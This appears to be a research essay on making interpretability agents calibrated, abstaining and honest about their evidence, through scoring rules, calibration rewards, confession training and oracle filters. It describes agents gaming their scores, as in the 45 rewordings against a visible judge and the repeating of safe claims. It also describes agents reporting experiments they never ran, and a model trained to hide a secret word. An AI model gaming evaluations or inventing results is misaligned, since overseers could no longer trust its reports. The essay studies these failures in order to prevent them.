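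Runs of one agent share a model, instructions, a toolkit and usually the same starting prompts, so they may well be closer to dependent than independent. Every run may recall the same publication or trust the same striking logit-lens reading. Using different models helps less than one might expect. Before attempting the software tasks, the three models in Kaddour and colleagues' study agreed in 87% of cases on whether the attempt would succeed, but 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the researchers had the models look for bugs in the finished code instead, the models agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct.

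Researchers can make an agent's runs less alike by starting each one from different prompts in different kinds of text. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, do something similar for methods that match neurons to concepts without an agent. They repeat the analysis on random resamples of the data and return a set of concepts that, under their assumptions, contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more generally that when several explanations fit the evidence, researchers publish all of them.

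Another check is to repeat the runs on shuffled readings. If ten runs agree as often on shuffled readings as on real ones, their agreement comes from the model or its instructions, not from the component.

### No direct measurement yet

No published study appears to have measured whether an interpretability agent's confidence in its explanations matches their accuracy. HYVE, for instance, attaches no probability to its verdicts. The results for oracles and coding agents suggest, but do not show, that a confidence score at the end of an interpretability agent's report would be too high and nearly uninformative.

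A researcher could test directly whether stated confidence tracks accuracy by having an agent give a probability for every claim about the 163 components in Khan and colleagues' benchmark, then comparing the claims with the planted roles. With one claim per component, sorted by stated probability into five equal bins, each bin would hold about 33 claims. If 80% of the claims in a bin were correct, the margin of error would be roughly 14 percentage points either way. The test would detect overconfidence as large as Kaddour and colleagues found, which was 34 points or more, but not a gap of five points.

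The same data would barely be enough to train a correction. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) estimates confidence from 48 features of an agent's whole run instead of its last step:

confidence = σ(w · x + b)

where x holds the features, w their learned weights, b a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For an interpretability agent, the features might include crashed experiments, rejected hypotheses and whether an intervention ever ran. Fitting 48 weights to 163 components would risk fitting noise. Calibration on planted circuits might also fail to carry over to naturally trained models, as the quality of Gemini 3.1 Pro's descriptions did.

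## Prompting and training agents to abstain or hedge

If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth more than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such grading is one reason language models still state falsehoods confidently after training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. Developers compare models and training methods by these scores, so a method that makes a model admit uncertainty can appear to make the model worse.

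*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

Both papers are about general question answering, but evaluations of interpretability agents can have the same flaw. In Khan and colleagues' benchmark, agents are expected to give a role for every component, and Haklay and colleagues' judge had to match every explanation to a published description. An agent gains nothing in either evaluation by reporting that its experiments were inconclusive.

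### A price for wrong answers

Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. An agent whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points. This is positive only if p is greater than t, so answering pays only above the threshold. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points and the expected score is 4p − 3. An answer that is 80% likely to be right is worth 0.2 points on average, and one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3, the value in the 2026 paper.)

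An evaluator can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving t points for an abstention and none for an error. If abstaining earns 75% credit, an agent should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their 2026 experiments because it is easier to understand.

To see how the penalty changes the best strategy, suppose an agent studies 100 components. It would be right 90% of the time on 60 of them and 40% of the time on the other 40, and it can tell the two groups apart.

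| Strategy | Right | Wrong | Score if errors are free | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain all 100 | 70 | 30 | 70 | −20 |
| Explain the 60 easier ones | 54 | 6 | 54 | 36 |
| Abstain on all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy alone favors the agent that explains everything, although 24 of its 30 errors come from components where it was probably wrong.

In Khan and colleagues' results, HYVE chose the right role tag for 67% to 79% of components, depending on the model. By the same arithmetic, at a 75% threshold, its tags would average 0.16 points per component with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.04 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, −0.04 with GPT-5.4 and −0.32 with Qwen-3-Coder-30B. The last two models would have scored higher by abstaining every time. HYVE had no option to abstain, and any of the four models might do much better if it could skip its doubtful cases.

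Kalai and colleagues recommend an "open rubric", in which the question states the scoring rule. A model that doesn't know the penalty for wrong answers has to guess how cautious to be, and it may lose points because it misjudged the rule rather than the question. When the rule was stated, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini, so it had apparently been withholding answers it could have given.

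They also tested a simple way to reduce errors on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Across 4,326 questions, this reduced the number of both wrong and right answers for every model. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject the method, but one who scores abstentions at a stated threshold may have reason to adopt it.

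Evaluators can also use stated thresholds to test a model's caution without asking it for a percentage. They can repeat the same questions at thresholds of 0, 0.5 and 0.9 and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty for errors rises, and whether the answers it still gives are right often enough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls this behavioral calibration. This test seems well suited to interpretability agents, since the confidence numbers that activation oracles wrote were almost useless.

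How confident an agent should be before it gives an explanation rather than abstaining depends on how the explanation will be used. Someone browsing a dictionary of features for ideas can tolerate a wrong label, but someone relying on an explanation to decide whether a model is safe to release needs a much higher threshold.

### Detail as a gamble

An agent also has to choose how much to claim. For example, "responds to some food words" might be 90% likely to be true and worth 1 point, while "fires on fruit" might be 50% likely to be true and worth 2 points because it is more informative.

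| Cost of an error | Expected score, vague claim | Expected score, specific claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If errors carry no penalty, the specific claim is the better choice even though it is as likely to be false as true. With any penalty above 0.25, it becomes the worse choice. At a penalty of 1, it is better only if its probability of being true is above 60%.

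The agent can often do better than either choice by running another experiment. Suppose the experiment shows for certain whether the neuron fires on fruit in general. Half of the time it confirms the specific claim, which earns 2. Otherwise the agent falls back on the vague claim, which is now 80% likely to be true and worth 0.6 on average. The expected score is

0.5 · 2 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 1.3

compared with 0.8 for writing the vague claim straight away. The experiment is worth 0.5 points, and 0.4 if errors are free.

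How an evaluator counts errors in long explanations also affects how much an agent should say. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* treats an answer as wrong if it contains any falsehood, though it acknowledges that degrees of error would be more natural for open-ended answers. Consider an agent that is 80% sure an attention head looks for people's names and, if it does, 95% sure that the head copies them. The full explanation has a 0.76 probability of being correct. At a 75% confidence threshold, its expected score is 0.04 points, while the first clause alone would score 0.2, so the agent would do best to leave out a well-supported detail.

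If the evaluator scores each clause separately, a clause that is 95% likely to be true adds 0.8 points on average, while one that is 60% likely to be true subtracts 0.6. The agent has a reason to keep the first and drop the second. Clause-level scoring takes more work because someone has to divide the explanation into claims. An agent might also repeat one safe claim in different words to collect the points more than once.

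### Prompts and report formats

An interpretability agent will seldom abstain if its instructions don't give it that option. Some prompts forbid hedging, and others require a unified hypothesis for every component. The simplest change is to allow "no clear pattern" as a final answer. The agent should also list what it tested, so readers can tell whether it abstained after two experiments or forty. It helps if the agent distinguishes between "no pattern fits these results", "several patterns fit" and "the experiments did not run", because each requires a different next step.

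Giving agents permission to abstain may not be enough. According to Goodfire, research agents struggle to decide when to accept a null result and when to try a few more strategies, and they tend to be too optimistic. An agent could write down a stopping rule before it starts, for instance that it will test three patterns on 50 new prompts each and report a null result if all three fail. This would at least prevent it from extending the search until something passes.

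A prompt can also state a confidence threshold, in the form Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks. Adding one such sentence made financial research agents stricter but no better at telling signal from noise, and an interpretability agent might respond the same way.

To make overclaims easier to spot, the agent can tie each claim to a numbered experiment. For the fruit neuron with its twelve recipe lines, a report might look like this:

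| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on fruit words in recipes | Experiment 1: fired on 6 of 6 lines with fruit, 0 of 6 without | Supported for these lines |
| Fires more strongly on citrus | Experiment 1: slightly higher readings for lemon and lime | Tentative, two readings |
| Fires on fruit in other text | None | Untested |
| Affects the next word | Experiment 2: ablation code crashed | No result |

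A one-line label made from this table could still read "fires on fruit in recipes; other text untested". Anyone who doubts the label can check it against the table. The table also records that the ablation crashed, so readers don't take the agent's silence about causes to mean it found no effect.

Citing a numbered experiment makes a claim easier to check but not more likely to be true. An agent could cite Experiment 1 for "fires on fruit in all text", and the citation would look like evidence until someone read the prompts and found only recipe lines. Ideally, the agent would also state in the entry what result would have counted against the claim. An agent that had to do this might notice that no recipe line could have counted against "in all text".

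Readers can trace an agent's numbers to their source only if the records are good enough. Goodfire found that agents working with separate scripts tend to save a new copy after each change, which leaves folders full of near-duplicates. The company now has its agents work in notebooks, which keep code, results and comments in one file, and has them name each notebook with a timestamp and a description.

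Goodfire also often sends several agents after the same open question, reasoning that the effort is worthwhile if one of them finds something useful. This is sensible for generating ideas. But ten agents have ten chances to report a false finding, so if only one reports a finding, its report needs to mention that the other nine found nothing, because that is also evidence.

These formats are reasonable, but no published experiment appears to have measured how much any of them reduces overclaiming by interpretability agents. Researchers could measure this fairly easily by giving the same agent the same planted circuits with and without each format and counting the unsupported clauses in its explanations.

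### Agents that keep rival hypotheses

An agent with a single hypothesis can collect many results that fit it without learning much. For instance, if a feature fires on mentions of fruit in recipes, testing more recipes can't show whether it fires on fruit in general or only in recipes. An agent that has to consider both hypotheses has a reason to test a prompt about an orchard in a novel. If it never runs such a test, it should report both hypotheses.

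*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that tests hypotheses about what a feature responds to, mainly for sparse autoencoder features in Google's Gemma-2 models. For each hypothesis, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then measures the activations. It scores the hypotheses and revises them based on where each one did badly. If two hypotheses with different meanings have comparable support, the agent labels the feature polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things, and reports both hypotheses.

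The researchers compared a one-shot label with four successive refinements by the same model and recorded which of the five came first.

| Model | Features | One-shot label first | Any refinement first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

These results are compatible with refinement improving labels or making no difference, because each one-shot label competed against four refinements. If all five labels were equally good and their scores varied independently, a refinement would score highest 80% of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that, and GPT-4o mini's is lower. However, the refinements of a feature are often nearly identical, and if all four were exactly the same, they would beat the one-shot label only 50% of the time by chance. Comparing the one-shot label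 with only the final refinement would be a fairer test.

The comparison also doesn't measure overclaiming. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando score explanations on seven measures, including how well a language model can use them to pick out activating texts, how strongly the activations differ between the two sets of prompts, and how coherent a language model finds the explanations. None of the seven counts untested claims or compares stated confidence with accuracy.

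In one of their examples, the one-shot label for a feature mentioned knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The refinements added that the text is informal French but kept the technology part. A high score would not show whether the feature fires just as strongly on informal French about cooking.

The scores are also noisy. Two of the refinements for this feature have almost the same meaning. With one, the prompts that should activate the feature did so more than the controls (p = 0.026), but with the other, they activated it less than the controls on average (p = 0.879). The agent writes new prompts for each hypothesis, so the difference may come more from the prompts than from the feature.

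Calling a feature "polysemantic" can itself be an overclaim. In another example, "coding snippets and equations" ranked first and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" second, so the agent concluded that the feature had more than one meaning. That may well be true, but both hypotheses could also have remained because the tests were too weak to eliminate either. The activation difference for the medical hypothesis was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.064), so "undecided between two explanations" would fit the evidence better.

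The agent's instructions also set stopping targets of 80% accuracy on 24 test prompts and 85% confidence. An explanation that is right on only 70% of prompts in the long run would still get at least 20 of 24 right about 11% of the time. With three rounds of fresh prompts, it would do so at least once about 30% of the time, so the accuracy target alone would let through a fair number of mediocre explanations. The confidence target adds little protection if the agent's stated confidence is unrelated to accuracy. The agent's prompts give "87%" as the confidence in three examples, just above the target, and a model might copy it.

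The agent can also drop a feature before it writes any hypothesis, if a language model judges the feature unrelated to the topics under study. It saves a record of the rejection, which is good practice, but an optional setting also deletes the feature from the results table. With that setting on, nearly every feature in the table will relate to the chosen topics, because the agent has removed the others.

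*Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) describes a second multi-step agent, which refines its explanations by testing them on new texts. On hard-to-interpret sparse autoencoder features, its explanations gave 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than existing one-shot methods. One feature that had seemed opaque to the researchers turned out to respond to parallels between concepts. As in the other study, the reported gain is in explanation scores, which give little information about whether the agent detected its own failures.

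Refinement may improve explanations while making overclaims worse, because each round tends to add another clause that needs testing. The extra rounds are cheap enough to leave money for testing clauses individually. With GPT-4o mini, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent cost about $0.006 per feature, compared with $0.0002 for a one-shot label.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Unlike prompting, training changes the model itself and can reward it for being honest. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Answers to reasoning tasks usually score 1 if right and 0 if wrong, which again encourages the model to guess.

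Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model write a confidence q along with its answer and subtracted the squared error of that confidence from the reward:

R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

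The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best to state its honest confidence, which earns an expected reward of p². If an answer is 60% likely to be right, the expected reward is 0.36 when the model writes 60%, 0.20 when it writes 100%, and 0 when it writes 0%. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best to give the answer to which it assigns the highest probability of being right.

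This second property depends on rewarding both correct answers and calibrated confidence. If the reward were only −(q − y)², the model could give an answer it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence and get the maximum score of zero. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, given at 60% confidence, would average −0.24. Damani and colleagues show that another common penalty, the logarithmic score, can fail in a similar way even with the correctness reward included. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given at 50% confidence, would then average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberate error given at 0% confidence would still score zero.

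The reward trains a model to hedge but not to abstain. Since p² is never negative, a model that gets zero reward for abstaining never does worse by answering, however unsure it is. The reader has to apply the threshold afterwards, for instance by ignoring everything below 75% confidence. One advantage is that different readers can use different thresholds on the same explanations.

The reward also doesn't encourage detail unless the evaluator assigns detail a value. If every true explanation earns the same, "responds to some words" is almost certain to be true and earns nearly the full point. The evaluator can instead multiply the reward by an explanation's worth. A vague food claim worth 1 and 90% likely to be true then scores 0.9² = 0.81, while a specific fruit claim worth 2 and 50% likely to be true scores 2 · 0.5² = 0.5. The specific claim scores higher once it is more than about 64%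 likely to be true.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights, in separate experiments on mathematics problems and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. The table compares the ordinary correctness reward with the combined reward.

| Training | Test | Reward | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
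| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Combined | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | Correctness | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | Combined | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | Correctness | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | Combined | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | Correctness | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | Combined | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

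The model trained only for correctness gave confidences that were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The combined reward made them informative with almost no loss of accuracy. Still, an AUROC of 0.69 means that when a right answer is compared with a wrong one, the wrong one gets the higher confidence nearly a third of the time. A second model, trained only to judge the first model's answers, did about as well as the combined reward on HotpotQA, better on mathematics (AUROC 0.78), and worse on the other datasets.

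Damani and colleagues also tested prompting alone. They gave the model trained only for correctness the same prompt as the model trained with the combined reward, asking it to analyze its uncertainty before giving a number. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the combined-reward model reached 0.09 even when it skipped the written analysis. At least for this small model, prompting improved calibration far less than training with a reward for it.

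In a third of the HotpotQA training examples, the researchers removed one of the two paragraphs that the model needed, and in another third they removed both. The model therefore had to learn that some questions come without enough evidence. Interpretability researchers could train an agent in the same way by using a planted circuit and withholding the experiment that would distinguish two explanations. Nobody appears to have published work on this, and a result for a 7-billion-parameter model that answers single questions may not hold for a large agent in a long session.

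### Confessions of misconduct

A confidence score won't show that an agent reported an ablation it never ran. In December 2025, OpenAI described a way to train models to confess this kind of failure. After its main answer, the model writes a separate statement about whether it followed its instructions and where it cut corners. Training rewards the statement only for honesty, and the statement doesn't affect the reward for the main answer.

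Rewarding confession separately from the report gives an agent a reason to confess. Suppose an agent earns a point for a convincing report that includes an invented ablation. If it loses the point by admitting the invention, training will favor silence. If it keeps the point whatever it admits and earns another for an honest admission, it scores highest by confessing. However, the agent is still rewarded for inventing the ablation, so the confession exposes the misconduct without removing the incentive for it.

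OpenAI's work on confessions covered general tasks, not explanations of neurons and attention heads. For an interpretability agent, confessions should work best for faults the agent can recognize, such as running 20 prompts instead of the planned 200. They should help less when an agent has tested only recipes but believes it has shown something about fruit in general. The grader also needs the experiment log to check whether a confession is honest. Even an honest confession helps only if readers see it, and they won't see a separate statement if someone copies just the one-line label into a dictionary.

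### Oracles that withhold an answer

Activation oracles offer evidence from interpretability, although they answer questions rather than run experiments. The researchers who introduced them acknowledged that an oracle "will frequently produce an answer even when confidence is low". Jakkli and colleagues later listed the lack of calibration training among the fixable reasons oracles do badly on safety questions.

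Torrielli and colleagues describe work by Bauer and colleagues (2026) that improves how oracles are trained and adds a filter for their answers. The filter samples several answers from the oracle and keeps one only if enough of them agree. It doesn't require the oracle to estimate its own reliability, and it doesn't make the oracle less likely to guess.

Torrielli and colleagues give an example of how such a filter can help. They asked their Qwen3.6-27B oracle for the secret word of a model trained to hide "blue". The oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. Over twenty samples, the right answer had 75% agreement and the wrong one 10%, so any cutoff in between would have kept the right answer and removed the wrong one.

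Filtering out answers with low agreement across repeated samples can reduce errors even if agreement is badly calibrated, as long as right answers tend to get more agreement than wrong ones. To choose a cutoff that gives a particular risk of error, an auditor also has to tune the sampling temperature so that agreement matches accuracy. An auditor who wants each remaining answer to be at least 75% likely to be right could then require 15 matching answers out of 20.

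### Blanket hedging

An agent could add "may" to every sentence and never state a falsehood outright, but readers couldn't tell from the hedges which explanations to trust. In the example with 100 components and a 75% threshold, an agent scores −20 if it explains everything, 0 if it abstains on everything, and 36 if it explains only the 60 easier components. Selective abstention therefore scores higher than abstaining on everything, provided that the agent can explain some components reliably and knows which ones they are.

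Verbal hedges are harder to score than abstentions, because "may" can mean 20% to one reader and 60% to another. A report could use a fixed scale on which "probably" always means a 60% to 80% chance. An evaluator can then check how often the "probably" claims turn out to be true. If a model uses the word for every claim, it won't distinguish the more reliable claims from the less reliable ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that explicit numbers can sound absurd in ordinary conversation, but some awkwardness is acceptable in a technical report.

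An evaluator should publish how many components the agent explained along with its error rate. An agent that chooses to explain only 20 components and gets 95% of them right isn't obviously better than one that explains 80 and gets 85% right.

### Hard but solvable components

A more worrying possibility is that an agent gives up on components it could have explained with another hour of work. In *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, some features looked uninterpretable until an agent tested them. If the first method had been allowed to abstain, it might have written "no clear pattern", and someone might have concluded that the features had no meaning.

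The abstention threshold should therefore govern what an agent writes, not when it stops working. Suppose an agent is 60% sure of an explanation, and a further experiment is equally likely to raise that to 90% or lower it to 30%. At a 75% threshold, writing the explanation now would lose 0.6 points on average, and abstaining would earn 0. Running the experiment first is worth

0.5 · 0.6 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.3

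because the agent can answer in the good case and abstain in the bad one. It should carry on unless the experiment costs more than that.

Agents can run only a limited number of experiments, so they will leave some solvable components unexplained. Components that combine several signals need more tests than those with a simple role, so a dictionary built by a cautious agent will contain mostly simple features. A reader who forgets the gaps may think the network is simpler than it is. Researchers could check for solvable components among the abstentions by giving a sample to people or a stronger agent. If they can explain many of them, the first agent was too cautious or stopped too early.

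### From planted functions to real networks

Training for calibration requires known answers, and most of those come from planted functions. An agent might learn that its claims about small compiled circuits are right 80% of the time and carry that confidence over to a real network, where they are right only 60% of the time. With a 75% confidence threshold for answering, where a correct claim earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the agent would keep answering because it expects to gain 0.2 points per claim, but it would lose 0.6 on average.

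Damani and colleagues' results suggest that this is a real danger, though it doesn't make the training useless. The model trained on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.03 on questions of the same kind and 0.21 on other datasets, where the untrained model's ECE was 0.40. On unfamiliar questions, the trained model's confidences in contradictory answers also sometimes added up to more than 100%. And question-answering datasets are probably more similar to one another than a two-component circuit is to a large language model.

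Researchers could calibrate an agent's confidence using real components whose roles are known from interventions. Five secret words were enough to tune the sampling temperature for the oracles, but explanations vary more than single words, and few components have been tested well. If an agent explains ten of them and gets eight right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Until more are available, it may be safest to report the agent's confidence on real networks as untested, even if it was very well calibrated on planted ones.

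### Training without an answer key

For most real components, nobody knows the correct explanation, so a training program has no obvious value for y in the reward. Another language model could supply a value by judging the explanation, but an agent trained this way may learn to write whatever the judge rates highly. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, which could see its automated score, tried 45 rewordings in a row for a gain of two percentage points.

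Measurements can fill part of the gap. An explanation implies predictions about new inputs, and a program can check them by running the network. For example, the agent could say it is 80% sure the neuron will fire on "pineapple" in a news report. The program would run that text, set y to 1 if the neuron fires and 0 if it doesn't, and apply the same reward. Interpretability researchers can check thousands of such predictions in a short time, which is an advantage over most other sciences. The evaluator should choose the inputs, because an agent that picks its own can get a nearly perfect reward by making predictions that are certain to come true.

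The same approach works for some causal claims, where the agent can predict what an ablation or a patch will do. It works less well for statements such as "this layer encodes geography", because people can derive different predictions from them. An agent trained only on predictions might be well calibrated about activations and still write "encodes" without good reason, so the evaluator would have to specify which predictions each such word implies.

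Abstention can also be trained without an answer key. If an evaluator shuffles a real neuron's readings, as in a null test, "no clear pattern" is the right answer whatever the neuron does. Mixing shuffled and unshuffled cases would provide as many examples of justified abstention as training needs. But the agent could learn a wrong rule, such as that large readings scattered over unrelated words mean shuffled data. It would then abstain on real neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and explain chance patterns in shuffled data that looked orderly. The evaluator would need to vary how it breaks the link between readings and words, and test the agent on null cases of a kind not used in training.
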